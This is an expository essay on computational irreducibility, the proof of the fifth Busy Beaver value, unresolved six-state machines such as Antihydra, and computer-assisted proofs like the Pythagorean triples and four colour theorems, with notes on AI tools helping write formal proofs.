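Wolfram made the general claim in a 1985 paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. For a single planet orbiting a star, a formula gives its position a million years from now as easily as its position tomorrow. Wolfram argued that many physical systems have no such formula, and that the only way to find out what they do is to simulate or watch them. He made computational irreducibility a central theme of his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). In a note on earlier ideas about the limits of science, he dismisses chaos and quantum measurement, where he suspects incomplete analysis is to blame, and says Gödel's theorem is much closer to what he means.

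Wolfram supports the claim with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which states that almost every process that is not obviously simple performs a computation as sophisticated as any other. A predictor could reach the result of such a process with less work only if it were more sophisticated than the process. If no predictor is, each one has to do as much work as the process does.

This doesn't follow unless "sophisticated" also covers speed. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Some of those computations are slow ways of getting results that a better program would get quickly, so they have shortcuts despite Rule 110's universality. Wolfram himself points out that universality guarantees only that suitable starting rows exist, and implies nothing about a particular row or how long a particular result takes.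 No one has proved that Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram expects it to be because of his principle, but the principle is not a theorem, and its phrase "obviously simple" has no exact definition.

### What mathematicians have proved

Some computations provably have no general shortcut. Suppose a program A could report what any program p prints within T steps, for any T, while using only about √T steps itself. We could then write a program D that runs A on D itself, with some large T, and prints something other than what A predicted. D finishes after little more than √T steps, well before step T, so A's report about D is wrong. Hence A cannot exist. This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. But D is constructed specifically to make A fail, and the theorem does not settle whether any particular natural process with a given start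 has a shortcut.

In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110, which nobody designed to be hard to predict, is P-complete. They did this by finding a much faster way to run programs on it than Cook's, which was exponentially slow. P-completeness means that one can efficiently translate every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time into a question about the colour of a cell in Rule 110. If many processors working in parallel could answer all such questions extremely fast, they could do the same for every polynomial-time problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible, though nobody has proved it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, concludes that one can compute a cell of Rule 110 only by simulating each step "without shortcuts". P-completeness doesn't imply this, because it is compatible with a method that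 cuts the work from t² to t^1.5. It also concerns the hardest starting rows, so predicting the pattern from a single black cell might still be easy.

Informally, a process is computationally irreducible if nothing can compute its result faster than running it step by step. No process meets this definition literally, because a machine that packs several cells into one symbol can update them all at once and gain any constant factor in speed. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a formal definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2012). Roughly, a process is irreducible if every efficient program for its nth state must compute, along the way, information from which all the earlier states can be quickly recovered. They proved that no program can compute such a process substantially faster than simulating it. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 meets their definition.

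Cryptographers use processes of this kind in time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described in 1996. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, and repeats this t times. Whoever set the puzzle knows the two prime factors of n and can skip the squarings. For example, if n = 77 = 7 × 11 and t = 1000, the answer is the remainder when 2^(2¹⁰⁰⁰) is divided by 77. Adding a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 to the exponent doesn't change this remainder, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves 16 when divided by 60, so 2¹⁶ gives the same remainder. Since 2¹⁶ = 65,536 leaves 9 when divided by 77, the answer is 9. Anyone can factor 77, but if the puzzle's n has 600 digits, nobody knows how to factor it. The solver then has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80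 trillion squarings that he expected to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years of squaring on a desktop computer.

Cryptographers assume that no other shortcut exists, but they may be wrong. The puzzle also shows that a long, failed search for a shortcut proves little. The squarings look as irreducible to a solver without the factors as Rule 30 does to everyone, but the person who set the puzzle has a shortcut.

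### Order at a coarser scale

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked in 2004 whether an automaton that is hard to predict cell by cell might become predictable if one ignores detail. Rule 146 is an example. It turns a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black, and from a random start the pattern looks random. If we group the cells into blocks of three, count a block as black only if all three of its cells are black, and look only at every third step, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block is black at the next step only if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now.

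The reason is that under Rule 146 three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row. Those five require seven in the row before, and so on. A group of three black cells at step 100 therefore requires 203 consecutive black cells at the start, which a random row practically never contains. This short argument completely explains a fact about every later row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through small blocks and found coarser rules of this sort for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, including Rule 110, for which general prediction is P-complete. This is good evidence against reading irreducibility as a ban on all prediction, but the coarse rules can lose a lot of information. In Rule 146, for example, nearly every block soon turns white and stays white, so the coarse rule is almost always right but gives almost no information about individual cells. The 16 exceptions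 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. Rule 30 therefore still has no known coarse description, though larger blocks might provide one.

Rule 30 has orderly regions, which Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, studied the run of black cells at the right-hand edge of the pattern in its usual orientation. In the first eight rows its length is 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1 and 6, and the next eight rows repeat these values except that the last is 7. For at least the first 64 rows, the length depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number, counting the starting row as 1. The diagonals parallel to either edge all become periodic, although Nersissian proved that their periods grow without limit deeper into the pattern. This order does not extend to the centre column,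 which crosses a new diagonal at every step. On the left, where the order is easy to see, the boundary between order and apparent disorder moved away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step over the first 100,000 steps, which Wolfram examined.

### Must an explanation follow every step?

The philosopher Mark Bedau used similar examples to define weak emergence. In his 1997 account, an overall property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the starting state, but only by simulation. He later described this as explanatory incompressibility. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows and shifts chaotically and settles down only after 1,103 steps. On Bedau's account, explaining why it stops growing requires simulating all 1,103 steps.

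This makes emergence a fact about the system instead of a sign of our ignorance, which is its main appeal. It also means that nobody can be sure a given property is weakly emergent, because someone may later find a shortcut. For most natural examples, the claim of weak emergence is no better supported than the claim about Rule 30.

A more serious objection is that Bedau treats explaining a property as deriving it from the state of every cell. The argument about five cells and seven satisfactorily explains why groups of three black cells vanish under Rule 146, without reference to the rest of the row. That explanation would be just as good if simulation were the only way to work out individual cells. A proof that a system is irreducible at small scale would therefore not prove that its large-scale behaviour lacks a short explanation. One would have to examine each question separately, including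 why the R-pentomino eventually halts, which might have an explanation that doesn't predict the exact step.

### What Wolfram concludes about AI

Wolfram's answer to whether AI will eventually solve all of science is "inevitably and firmly no". An AI is also a computation, so it can't jump ahead of an irreducible process any more than a person can. He also says that every irreducible system has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, that science mostly works inside them, and that AI could help find more. Part of his conclusion doesn't depend on Rule 30, because Turing's result on the halting problem already rules out a complete solution if "all of science" includes every question about what every program will do.

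There is less evidence about the questions that scientists do ask. Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour. The network had to predict the next 64 steps of a pattern 64 cells wide from its first part. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. Wolfram admits that more training might have brought further sudden improvements. A failure like this is weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because a network can fail even when an excellent one exists. Under Rule 90, every later cell depends on whether a fixed set of starting cells contains an odd number of black ones, and neural networks are notoriously bad at learning odd-or-even functions from examples.

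The guarantee of infinitely many pockets of reducibility is also weaker than it sounds, because those pockets may not contain the answers people want, and Wolfram concedes that nature often determines which questions we ask. There are already infinitely many easy facts about Rule 30, such as that its leftmost black cell is black at step 1, at step 2, and so on.

According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Wolfram has also argued that if we insist on machine learning that we can understand, we cut it off from the power of irreducible processes. The argument has some merit, but we can use an irreducible process and still understand why we use it. For many years the Wolfram Language, Wolfram's programming system, generated its random numbers with Rule 30 on a finite row of cells. Nobody could explain any particular bit, but the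 reason for choosing the rule was simply that its output passed the tests for randomness.

Wolfram's contrast between running every step and finding a pocket of reducibility leaves out a possibility that matters more for distillation. Suppose a larger network learned to predict the complicated parts with far less computation than the automaton uses. The process would then be reducible, and the shortcut would consist of millions of numerical weights. Irreducibility would no longer rule out a human-sized explanation, but the weights would not be one.

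## The fifth Busy Beaver value

Rule 30 runs for ever, so people ask what colour a cell has at a given step. A Turing machine may halt, so people can also ask whether it ever does, a question with a one-bit answer. Running the machine for long enough will show that it halts if it does, but only a proof can show that it never halts. The Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, orders these questions by length, starting with the shortest.

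### A function that outgrows every computable one

A machine in this game has n states and a tape whose cells all start at 0. In each step it writes a symbol and moves one cell left or right. A five-state machine has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either holds one of 20 possible instructions or is empty, and the machine halts if it reaches an empty entry. Such a table takes about 44 bits to write down.

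S(n), which many writers call BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, excluding machines that never halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

Anyone who knew S(n) could find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can calculate S(n) for every n.

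S also eventually exceeds every function f that a program can calculate. A machine with m states can write m 1s on the tape. With a fixed number c of further states, it can double m, calculate f(2m), and count up to the result, which takes more than f(2m) steps. This machine has m + c states, which is fewer than 2m when m is larger than c, so S(2m) is larger than f(2m) for all such m. The same argument works for odd numbers if the machine adds 1 after doubling.

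### What the champion computes

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock ran a computer search for about ten days and found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Its behaviour is simple to describe. From time to time the tape holds an unbroken row of x 1s and nothing else, with the head on the cell just to the left of the row and the machine in state A. What happens next depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3.

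- If x = 3k, the machine produces a row of 5k + 6 after 5k² + 19k + 15 steps.
- If x = 3k + 1, it produces a row of 5k + 9 after 5k² + 25k + 27 steps.
- If x = 3k + 2, it halts after 6k + 12 steps.

The blank tape counts as x = 0. From there the rows have lengths 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12,284. The last of these is 3 × 4094 + 2, so the machine halts. The fifteen step counts add up to 47,176,870. The machine keeps multiplying a number by about 5/3 until dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If the remainders behaved like random ones, a run would avoid 2 for this long only about once in 200 tries, but the search went through millions of machines and selected the one that ran longest.

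A person can check this account with a pencil in an afternoon, and it fully explains why the machine runs for 47,176,870 steps.

### The other 181 million machines

The champion shows only that S(5) is at least 47,176,870. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that establishing the value also requires a proof that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Radó wrote in 1963 that even S(4) seemed entirely hopeless. Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107 twenty years later, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove S(5).

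One difficulty was checking the proofs, and readers had to take Brady's word for part of his. He had studied the last undecided machines in long printouts and reported that he had "determined to the author's satisfaction that none of these machines will ever stop." In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who used the name Skelet, published a program that left 43 five-state machines undecided, but few people could judge its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal.

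In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project that anyone could join. Most contributors were programmers or students without an academic post. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof in Coq that built on two years of the project's work. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) wrote up the proof for human readers in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, and Stérin presented it in June 2026 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

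There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, ways to fill in a table of ten entries. The proof avoids most of them with a method of Brady's. The method starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches an empty entry, creates one new machine for each way of filling that entry, and repeats the process with each new machine. Entries that a machine never reaches stay empty, and states are named in order of first use, so the method doesn't produce copies that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. The proof runs 48,379,894 of them until they halt, and must show that each of the other 133,005,895 never halts.

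About 95 per cent of the machines that run for ever end up in a loop. Blanchard and colleagues give an example whose only empty entry is for reading a 1 in state A. After 13 steps, the tape is blank again and the machine is in state D. Eight steps later, the tape is blank and the machine is in state D again, two cells further to the right. A blank tape looks the same from every cell, so the machine must repeat those eight steps for ever, without reading a 1 in state A.

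Other machines never repeat themselves. Consider this one, with three states:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to C | Write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | Halt | Write 1, move left, go to A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a row of 1s that grows at both ends, so each sweep takes longer than the one before. To prove that it never halts, we describe a set of situations that it cannot leave, in all of which the tape holds one unbroken row of 1s. In state A, the head is on the row or just to its left. In state B, the head is on the row or just to its right. In state C, the head is on the row. The row may be empty only in state A.

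The set contains the blank tape at the start, and each step leads from one situation in the set to another, which can be checked against the table. For example, when B reaches the 0 to the right of the row, it writes a 1 and moves left, which puts the machine in state C on a 1. Since C is always on a 1, the machine never reaches C's empty entry. The set also contains situations that never occur, such as C in the middle of a long row, but the proof still works because no step leads out of the set and no situation in it is a halt.

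All the project's more powerful methods look for sets of this kind. One method, which builds the set from short strings of neighbouring symbols, settled 6,005,142 machines. More elaborate versions of it settled a few thousand others. For 40 machines, the Coq proof contains a finished description of the set, which is a certificate in the sense used earlier, and Coq checks only that the set meets the conditions.

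The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, and each needed its own proof. Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for any computer to run one by one, and then enters a loop. Skelet #10 counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. Skelet #17 works through a disguised Gray code, a way of listing binary numbers so that each differs from the next in one digit. Its proof fills a separate article and takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

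The whole proof has about 38,000 lines, and a computer with 13 processor cores checks it in about 45 minutes. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms. A second formal proof, in Lean, was completed in July 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin by people who work on the problem, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate all the cases except Skelet #17 and Skelet #1, and proofs for those two followed within eleven days.

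### A short explanation and a long list

The fifteen rounds of arithmetic explain why S(5) is at least 47,176,870. The proof that it is no larger depends on a list of 181 million verdicts, and no single idea lies behind all of them. A program of 38,000 lines generates the list, so it is far from incompressible. The value of S(5), a 26-bit number, is an even shorter description, because anyone who accepts it can reproduce every verdict by running each machine for that many steps. Similarly, the first n bits of Chaitin's Omega are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. But running the machines this way gives only the verdicts, without explaining why a machine such as Skelet #17 runs forever.

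Nobody has shown that a shorter proof is impossible, and a better general method might handle some of the thirteen difficult machines together. But there is a limit to how far the proof could shrink. Any proof that S(5) = 47,176,870, combined with a run showing that Skelet #17 doesn't halt within 47,176,870 steps, proves that Skelet #17 never halts. The same is true of the other twelve machines, so an explanation of the value has to contain, in some form, a reason why each of the thirteen never halts. Some of these machines have little in common, such as the one that works as a Fibonacci counter and the one that works as a disguised Gray code.

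### Antihydra

With six states, the game produces questions that nobody has yet been able to answer. In June 2024 mxdys reported a machine with seemingly random behaviour, and another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what it does. They named it Antihydra. Its table takes about 56 bits to write down, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives an equivalent rule.

The process starts with h = 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if h is even or subtracts 1 if h is odd, then replaces h with 3h/2, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which requires more than twice as many odd values of h as even ones up to that point.

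The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and after these seven numbers the counter stands at 11. If even and odd numbers turn up like heads and tails, the counter rises by half a point per round on average and should move ever further from −1. The chance of a disaster can be calculated. Let P(n) be the probability that a counter at n ever falls to −1. The next round takes it to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal chances, so

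P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2).

Substituting P(n) = xⁿ⁺¹ gives x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, and the relevant solution is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A halt is therefore more likely than not at the start. But simulations have now covered 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, and the counter is above 2³⁷, so the estimated chance of it ever reaching −1 is now less than 1 in 10^(28 billion).

Researchers say that Antihydra "probviously" runs for ever, borrowing a word from the mathematician John Conway. The probabilistic argument is not a proof, because the sequence is not random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt even when there is a proof that it won't. Apart from a shift of one, the numbers in the sequence are K × (3/2)ᵗ rounded down, for some constant K, and mathematicians know very little about how such products behave. To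 show that Antihydra never halts, it would be enough to prove that odd numbers never exceed two thirds of the sequence. This is much weaker than proving that they make up half of it, but nobody has proved it.

Antihydra's numbers grow longer with every round, so a program that simulates each round in turn does work proportional to the square of the number of rounds. Greg Kuperberg wrote one that uses fast multiplication to jump over many rounds at once, and its work grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Antihydra is therefore reducible to a useful extent, but reaching round 275 billion faster doesn't show what happens in the rounds after it.

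| | Is S(5) equal to 47,176,870? | Does Antihydra ever halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | Radó's definition and two numbers | 56 bits |
| Cost of finding the answer | Ten days of computing for the champion, and two years of volunteers' work for the other machines | Unknown |
| Cost of checking it | 45 minutes on 13 processor cores | Unknown |
| Shortest explanation known | Fifteen rounds of arithmetic, and a 38,000-line proof | None, only a probability estimate |
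| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Only apparent | Does not arise without a proof |

### The six-state search

Antihydra is one of about twenty known six-state "Cryptids", machines that follow a simple rule but for which the question of whether they halt depends on an unsolved problem that mathematicians believe is hard. Nobody can determine S(6) without working out whether each of them halts. Some probably do, but only after too many steps for anyone to simulate.

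The current six-state champion, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps before halting, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The notation 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The champion's step count exceeds a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, whose height is a third tower with a little over eight levels.

The same method of enumeration produces about 33 billion six-state machines. Of these, 1,458,704 were undecided in early May 2023 and 9,366 on the day mxdys reported Antihydra. BusyBeaverWiki gives 608 for 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines only once. Contributors removed 327 machines from the list in the first eight months of 2026 and 391 in the following two. BusyBeaverWiki reports that by August a language model had written Rocq proofs for dozens of machines under mxdys's direction, and it attributes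 much of September's progress to AI solvers. Neither the models nor the volunteers have settled Antihydra, and Blanchard and colleagues predict, in what they call a long tradition of hope, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

### Machines that encode famous conjectures

Antihydra turned up by chance, but one can also design a machine for a specific problem. A machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture halts only if the conjecture is false. The same approach works for any statement of the form "no number is a counterexample". The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, has an equivalent of that form, and so does the consistency of ZFC. The machine for ZFC lists every ZFC proof and halts if one ends in a contradiction.

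In 2016 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the first explicit machines of reasonable size, built by his student Adam Yedidia, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. The machine for Goldbach's conjecture had 4,888 states and the one for the Riemann hypothesis had 5,372. ZFC cannot determine the behavior of a third machine, which had 7,918 states. Others have since greatly reduced these numbers. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists the following smallest machines as of late October 2026, and the numbers of bits are calculated from the numbers of states.

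| The machine halts only if | States | Bits needed for the table | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture is false | 21 | About 270 | Google DeepMind's claim, not independently verified; a machine with 25 states has a proof in Lean |
| The Riemann hypothesis is false | 95 | About 1,630 | Google DeepMind's claim, not independently verified; a preprint by Joseph Shunia describes one with 120 states |
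| ZFC is inconsistent | 215 | About 4,200 | A proof in Rocq |

At the start of October 2026, the smallest published machine for ZFC had 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four improvements between 11 and 21 October, the last by Vladimir Reshetnikov. In the last three, people used ChatGPT, Claude or both to find the machine or write the formal proof.

If ZFC is consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this. Such a proof would establish ZFC's own consistency, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. ZFC also cannot prove the value of S(215), because a proof that S(215) equals some number b, together with a run of b steps, would prove that the machine never halts. The smallest n for which ZFC, the axiom system nearly all mathematicians use, cannot prove the value of S(n) is therefore between six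 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

### Short questions with long answers

These examples suggest that a question's length is a poor guide to how long the justification of its answer must be, and one can prove a precise version of this. Suppose that a formal system F proves only true statements, and that there is a computable function g such that whenever F can prove that an n-state machine never halts, it has a proof of at most g(n) symbols.

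We can build a machine P that searches all proofs in F of up to g(n) symbols, where n is the number of states P has, for a proof that P never halts. (A standard trick lets a machine contain its own description.) If P finds such a proof, it halts, and otherwise it goes into a simple loop. P cannot find one, because it would then halt and F would have proved something false, so P ends up in the loop. F can prove this by writing out the finite search step by step, but that proof must be longer than g(n) symbols, which contradicts the assumption that g(n) symbols are always enough. The argument works however fast g grows.

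The argument concerns the worst cases, and P is an artificial machine. Most five-state machines that run forever can be proved to do so in a few lines, but the proof for Skelet #17, whose table is just as short, is as long as an article.

Machines built around famous problems give a more natural example. In his 1965 doctoral thesis, James Randels described a machine, with fewer than 400 states by his count, that halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Nobody knew whether it would halt until 1994, when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and so showed that it won't. His proof runs to more than a hundred pages and depends on a great deal of earlier mathematics. The 95-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis will never halt either, if it works as claimed and the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis is correct.

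## Theorems proved by exhaustive search

Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. If every whole number is coloured red or blue, must some triple be all one colour? Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham were asking this by the mid-1970s, and Graham later offered 100 dollars for the answer. As with S(5), a computer found the answer by working through an enormous number of cases. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured without a one-colour triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Ten years later mathematicians found a proof, only a few pages long, of part of the result.

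### A puzzle about 3,745 numbers

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, which is a number with 2,356 digits, so nobody can try them all. Heule and colleagues turned the question into a puzzle in logic. It has a variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple adds two rules, known as clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

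which means that at least one of the three is red and at least one is blue. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825, so the puzzle has 18,944 clauses, and a program of 19 lines writes them out. SAT solvers are programs that either find values satisfying all the clauses of such a puzzle or show that there are none.

Two simplifications come first. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can ignore that triple, because we can change the number's colour at the end. Dropping the triple may leave other numbers with only one triple, so we can repeat the step. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, count 2,136 triples that drop out this way. Since swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference, we can also declare one number red from the start. Heule and colleagues chose 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples. This leaves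 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples.

If two numbers in a triple are red, the third must be blue. Choosing colours for a few numbers therefore determines the colours of many others, and eventually some number would have to be both red and blue. The solver then records the choices that led to this contradiction as a new clause, so it never tries that combination again.

This works well when the solver can reach a contradiction in a few steps, and badly when it needs many. So Heule and colleagues first used a different program to split the puzzle into a million cases. Each case fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers, and together the cases cover every possible colouring. The program then split each case again, which produced billions of smaller ones. The choice of which number to split on greatly affected the running time. They estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours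 with the standard settings. After they tuned the settings by hand, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 processor cores.

### The proof and its certificate

Anyone can check a good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. To show that no colouring works for 7,825, Heule and colleagues recorded each new clause the solver derived. To check a clause, a program assumes it is false and follows the forced colours until it reaches a contradiction. The last clause is empty, which means no colouring works.

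These lists of clauses make up the 200 terabytes. CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016) estimates that a person would need 10 billion years to read them. They still took up 14 terabytes after compression, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that contains only the list of cases. A solver can rebuild the full proof from it in about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the result takes another 16,000. Checking the theorem this way takes almost as much computation as the original search, whereas the prime factors of a large number are much quicker to check than to find.

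Other researchers have since removed most of the reasons for doubt. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a repeat of the computation in which a checker that had been proved correct in Coq confirmed all million cases in 2,608 processor days. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp then used Coq to prove that the logic puzzle corresponds to the question about triples.

Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as, for a human reader, "a giant heap of random information". In the strict sense the heap isn't random at all, because a short program generates it. But the search did produce one fact that looks like an explanation. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 other numbers have the same colour in every good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. Two of them, 5,180 and 5,865, are both red, and

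5180² + 5865² = 7825²,

so 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625 and 7,800 are both blue, and

625² + 7800² = 7825²,

so 7,825 would have to be red. This explains in two lines why the colouring breaks down at 7,825, if one already knows the colours of the other four numbers. The only known reason for those colours is the search.

### A shorter proof of half the theorem

Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem had a proof that people could read, or whether the gigantic division into cases was "the best there is". They also considered that the same might hold for three colours, four colours and so on, with the proofs growing so fast that no single proof in ZFC covers every number of colours.

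In September 2026 two preprints gave short proofs that every red–blue colouring of the whole numbers contains a one-colour Pythagorean triple. Leng (2026), in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, presents an argument that ChatGPT found after failing for ten hours to solve the general problem, with any number of colours. Suppose a colouring has no one-colour triple, and let c(a) be +1 if the number a is red and −1 if it is blue. Every triple a, b, d then contains both colours, so two of the products c(a)c(b), c(a)c(d) and c(b)c(d) are −1 and the third is +1, and they add up to −1. Multiplying a triple by any whole number gives another triple, so the same is true of all its multiples, and the averages of the three products also add up to −1. Leng chooses a large family of triples for which earlier work determines the limit of each average. Two of the limits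 are the square of the same number and the third is the square of a length, so none of them is negative and they cannot add up to −1.

The argument is easy to follow in outline, but it relies on facts about the averages from a series of difficult papers, one of them 90 pages long. *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Wesley, 2026) takes seven pages and uses neither those results nor a long computation. Xiao (2026) accepts both as proofs of the two-colour result in *Quantitative lower bound for Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers*, a paper on a related problem, and notes that the question for three or more colours is still open.

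The new proofs concern all the whole numbers, and a standard argument then shows that a colouring must fail at some finite point. Leng's method doesn't tell us where, because it works with limits. We now have a readable explanation of why there is a last number that a colouring can reach, but only the 2016 search shows that this number is 7,824.

### Four colours

The four colour theorem is the best-known theorem with a computer proof, but that proof has a readable argument at its centre. In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. We can replace each country with a dot and join the dots of neighbouring countries with lines. Adding lines until every region between them is a triangle can only make the colouring harder, so it is enough to consider networks of triangles.

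Suppose some network needs five colours, and take the smallest one that does. Give each dot with d neighbours the number 6 − d. Euler's formula implies that these numbers add up to 12, so at least one dot has five neighbours or fewer. If a dot has three neighbours, we can remove it, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour its neighbours don't use.

Suppose the dot has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. We start at the red neighbour and follow every path that uses only red and blue dots. If these paths don't reach the blue neighbour, we swap red and blue along them, which frees red for the middle dot. If they do reach it, they separate the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap green and yellow along the paths from the green neighbour, which frees green. Either way we can colour the middle dot, which contradicts the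 assumption that we had a counterexample.

Alfred Kempe published a similar argument for five neighbours in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. The proof needs clusters larger than a single dot with five neighbours. In these clusters, known as reducible configurations, every colouring of the other dots can be adjusted until it extends to the cluster. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found 1,482 of them in 1976. To show that every possible counterexample contains at least one, they moved the numbers 6 − d between nearby dots by fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some dot must end up with a positive number. They showed that near any such dot there is either a configuration from the list or a small ring of dots that also allows a reduction. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their account of what a reader faced, including 50 pages of text and diagrams,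 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages on microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, which Georges Gonthier turned into a formal proof in Coq in 2005. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use more than 8,200 configurations, and their programs handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups. They write that no person needs to look at the configurations. Yet their proof gives more insight than the shorter ones, which show only that a reducible cluster or ring exists somewhere in the network. The new proof shows that there are many almost everywhere, including in large "flat" areas where the numbers have evened out to zero. As a result, a computer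 can now colour a map with n countries in a time that grows only slightly faster than n, instead of with n².

| | No good colouring of 1 to 7,825 | No good colouring of all whole numbers | Four colours are enough for any map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | One line | One line | One line |
| Cost of finding the answer | About 35,000 processor hours | At first the same search; a short proof took ten more years | 124 years, and 1,200 hours of computing |
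| Cost of checking it | About 29,000 processor hours, starting from the certificate | Reading seven pages | Running Gonthier's proof in Coq |
| Shortest explanation known | The list of cases | Wesley's proof | A readable argument and 633 configurations |
| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Only apparent | Does not arise | Only apparent |

### What an explanatory proof is

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a person can go through all of it and see that each step follows. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already treated surveyability as central to proof, as *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) recounts. Nobody has surveyed all the configurations in Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko compared the computer's part to an experiment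 and concluded that we know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, as we know facts in physics. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check proofs, and that a proof too long to survey is still a proof. Gonthier's work has since made an error very unlikely, but we still have to trust the machine that runs Coq.

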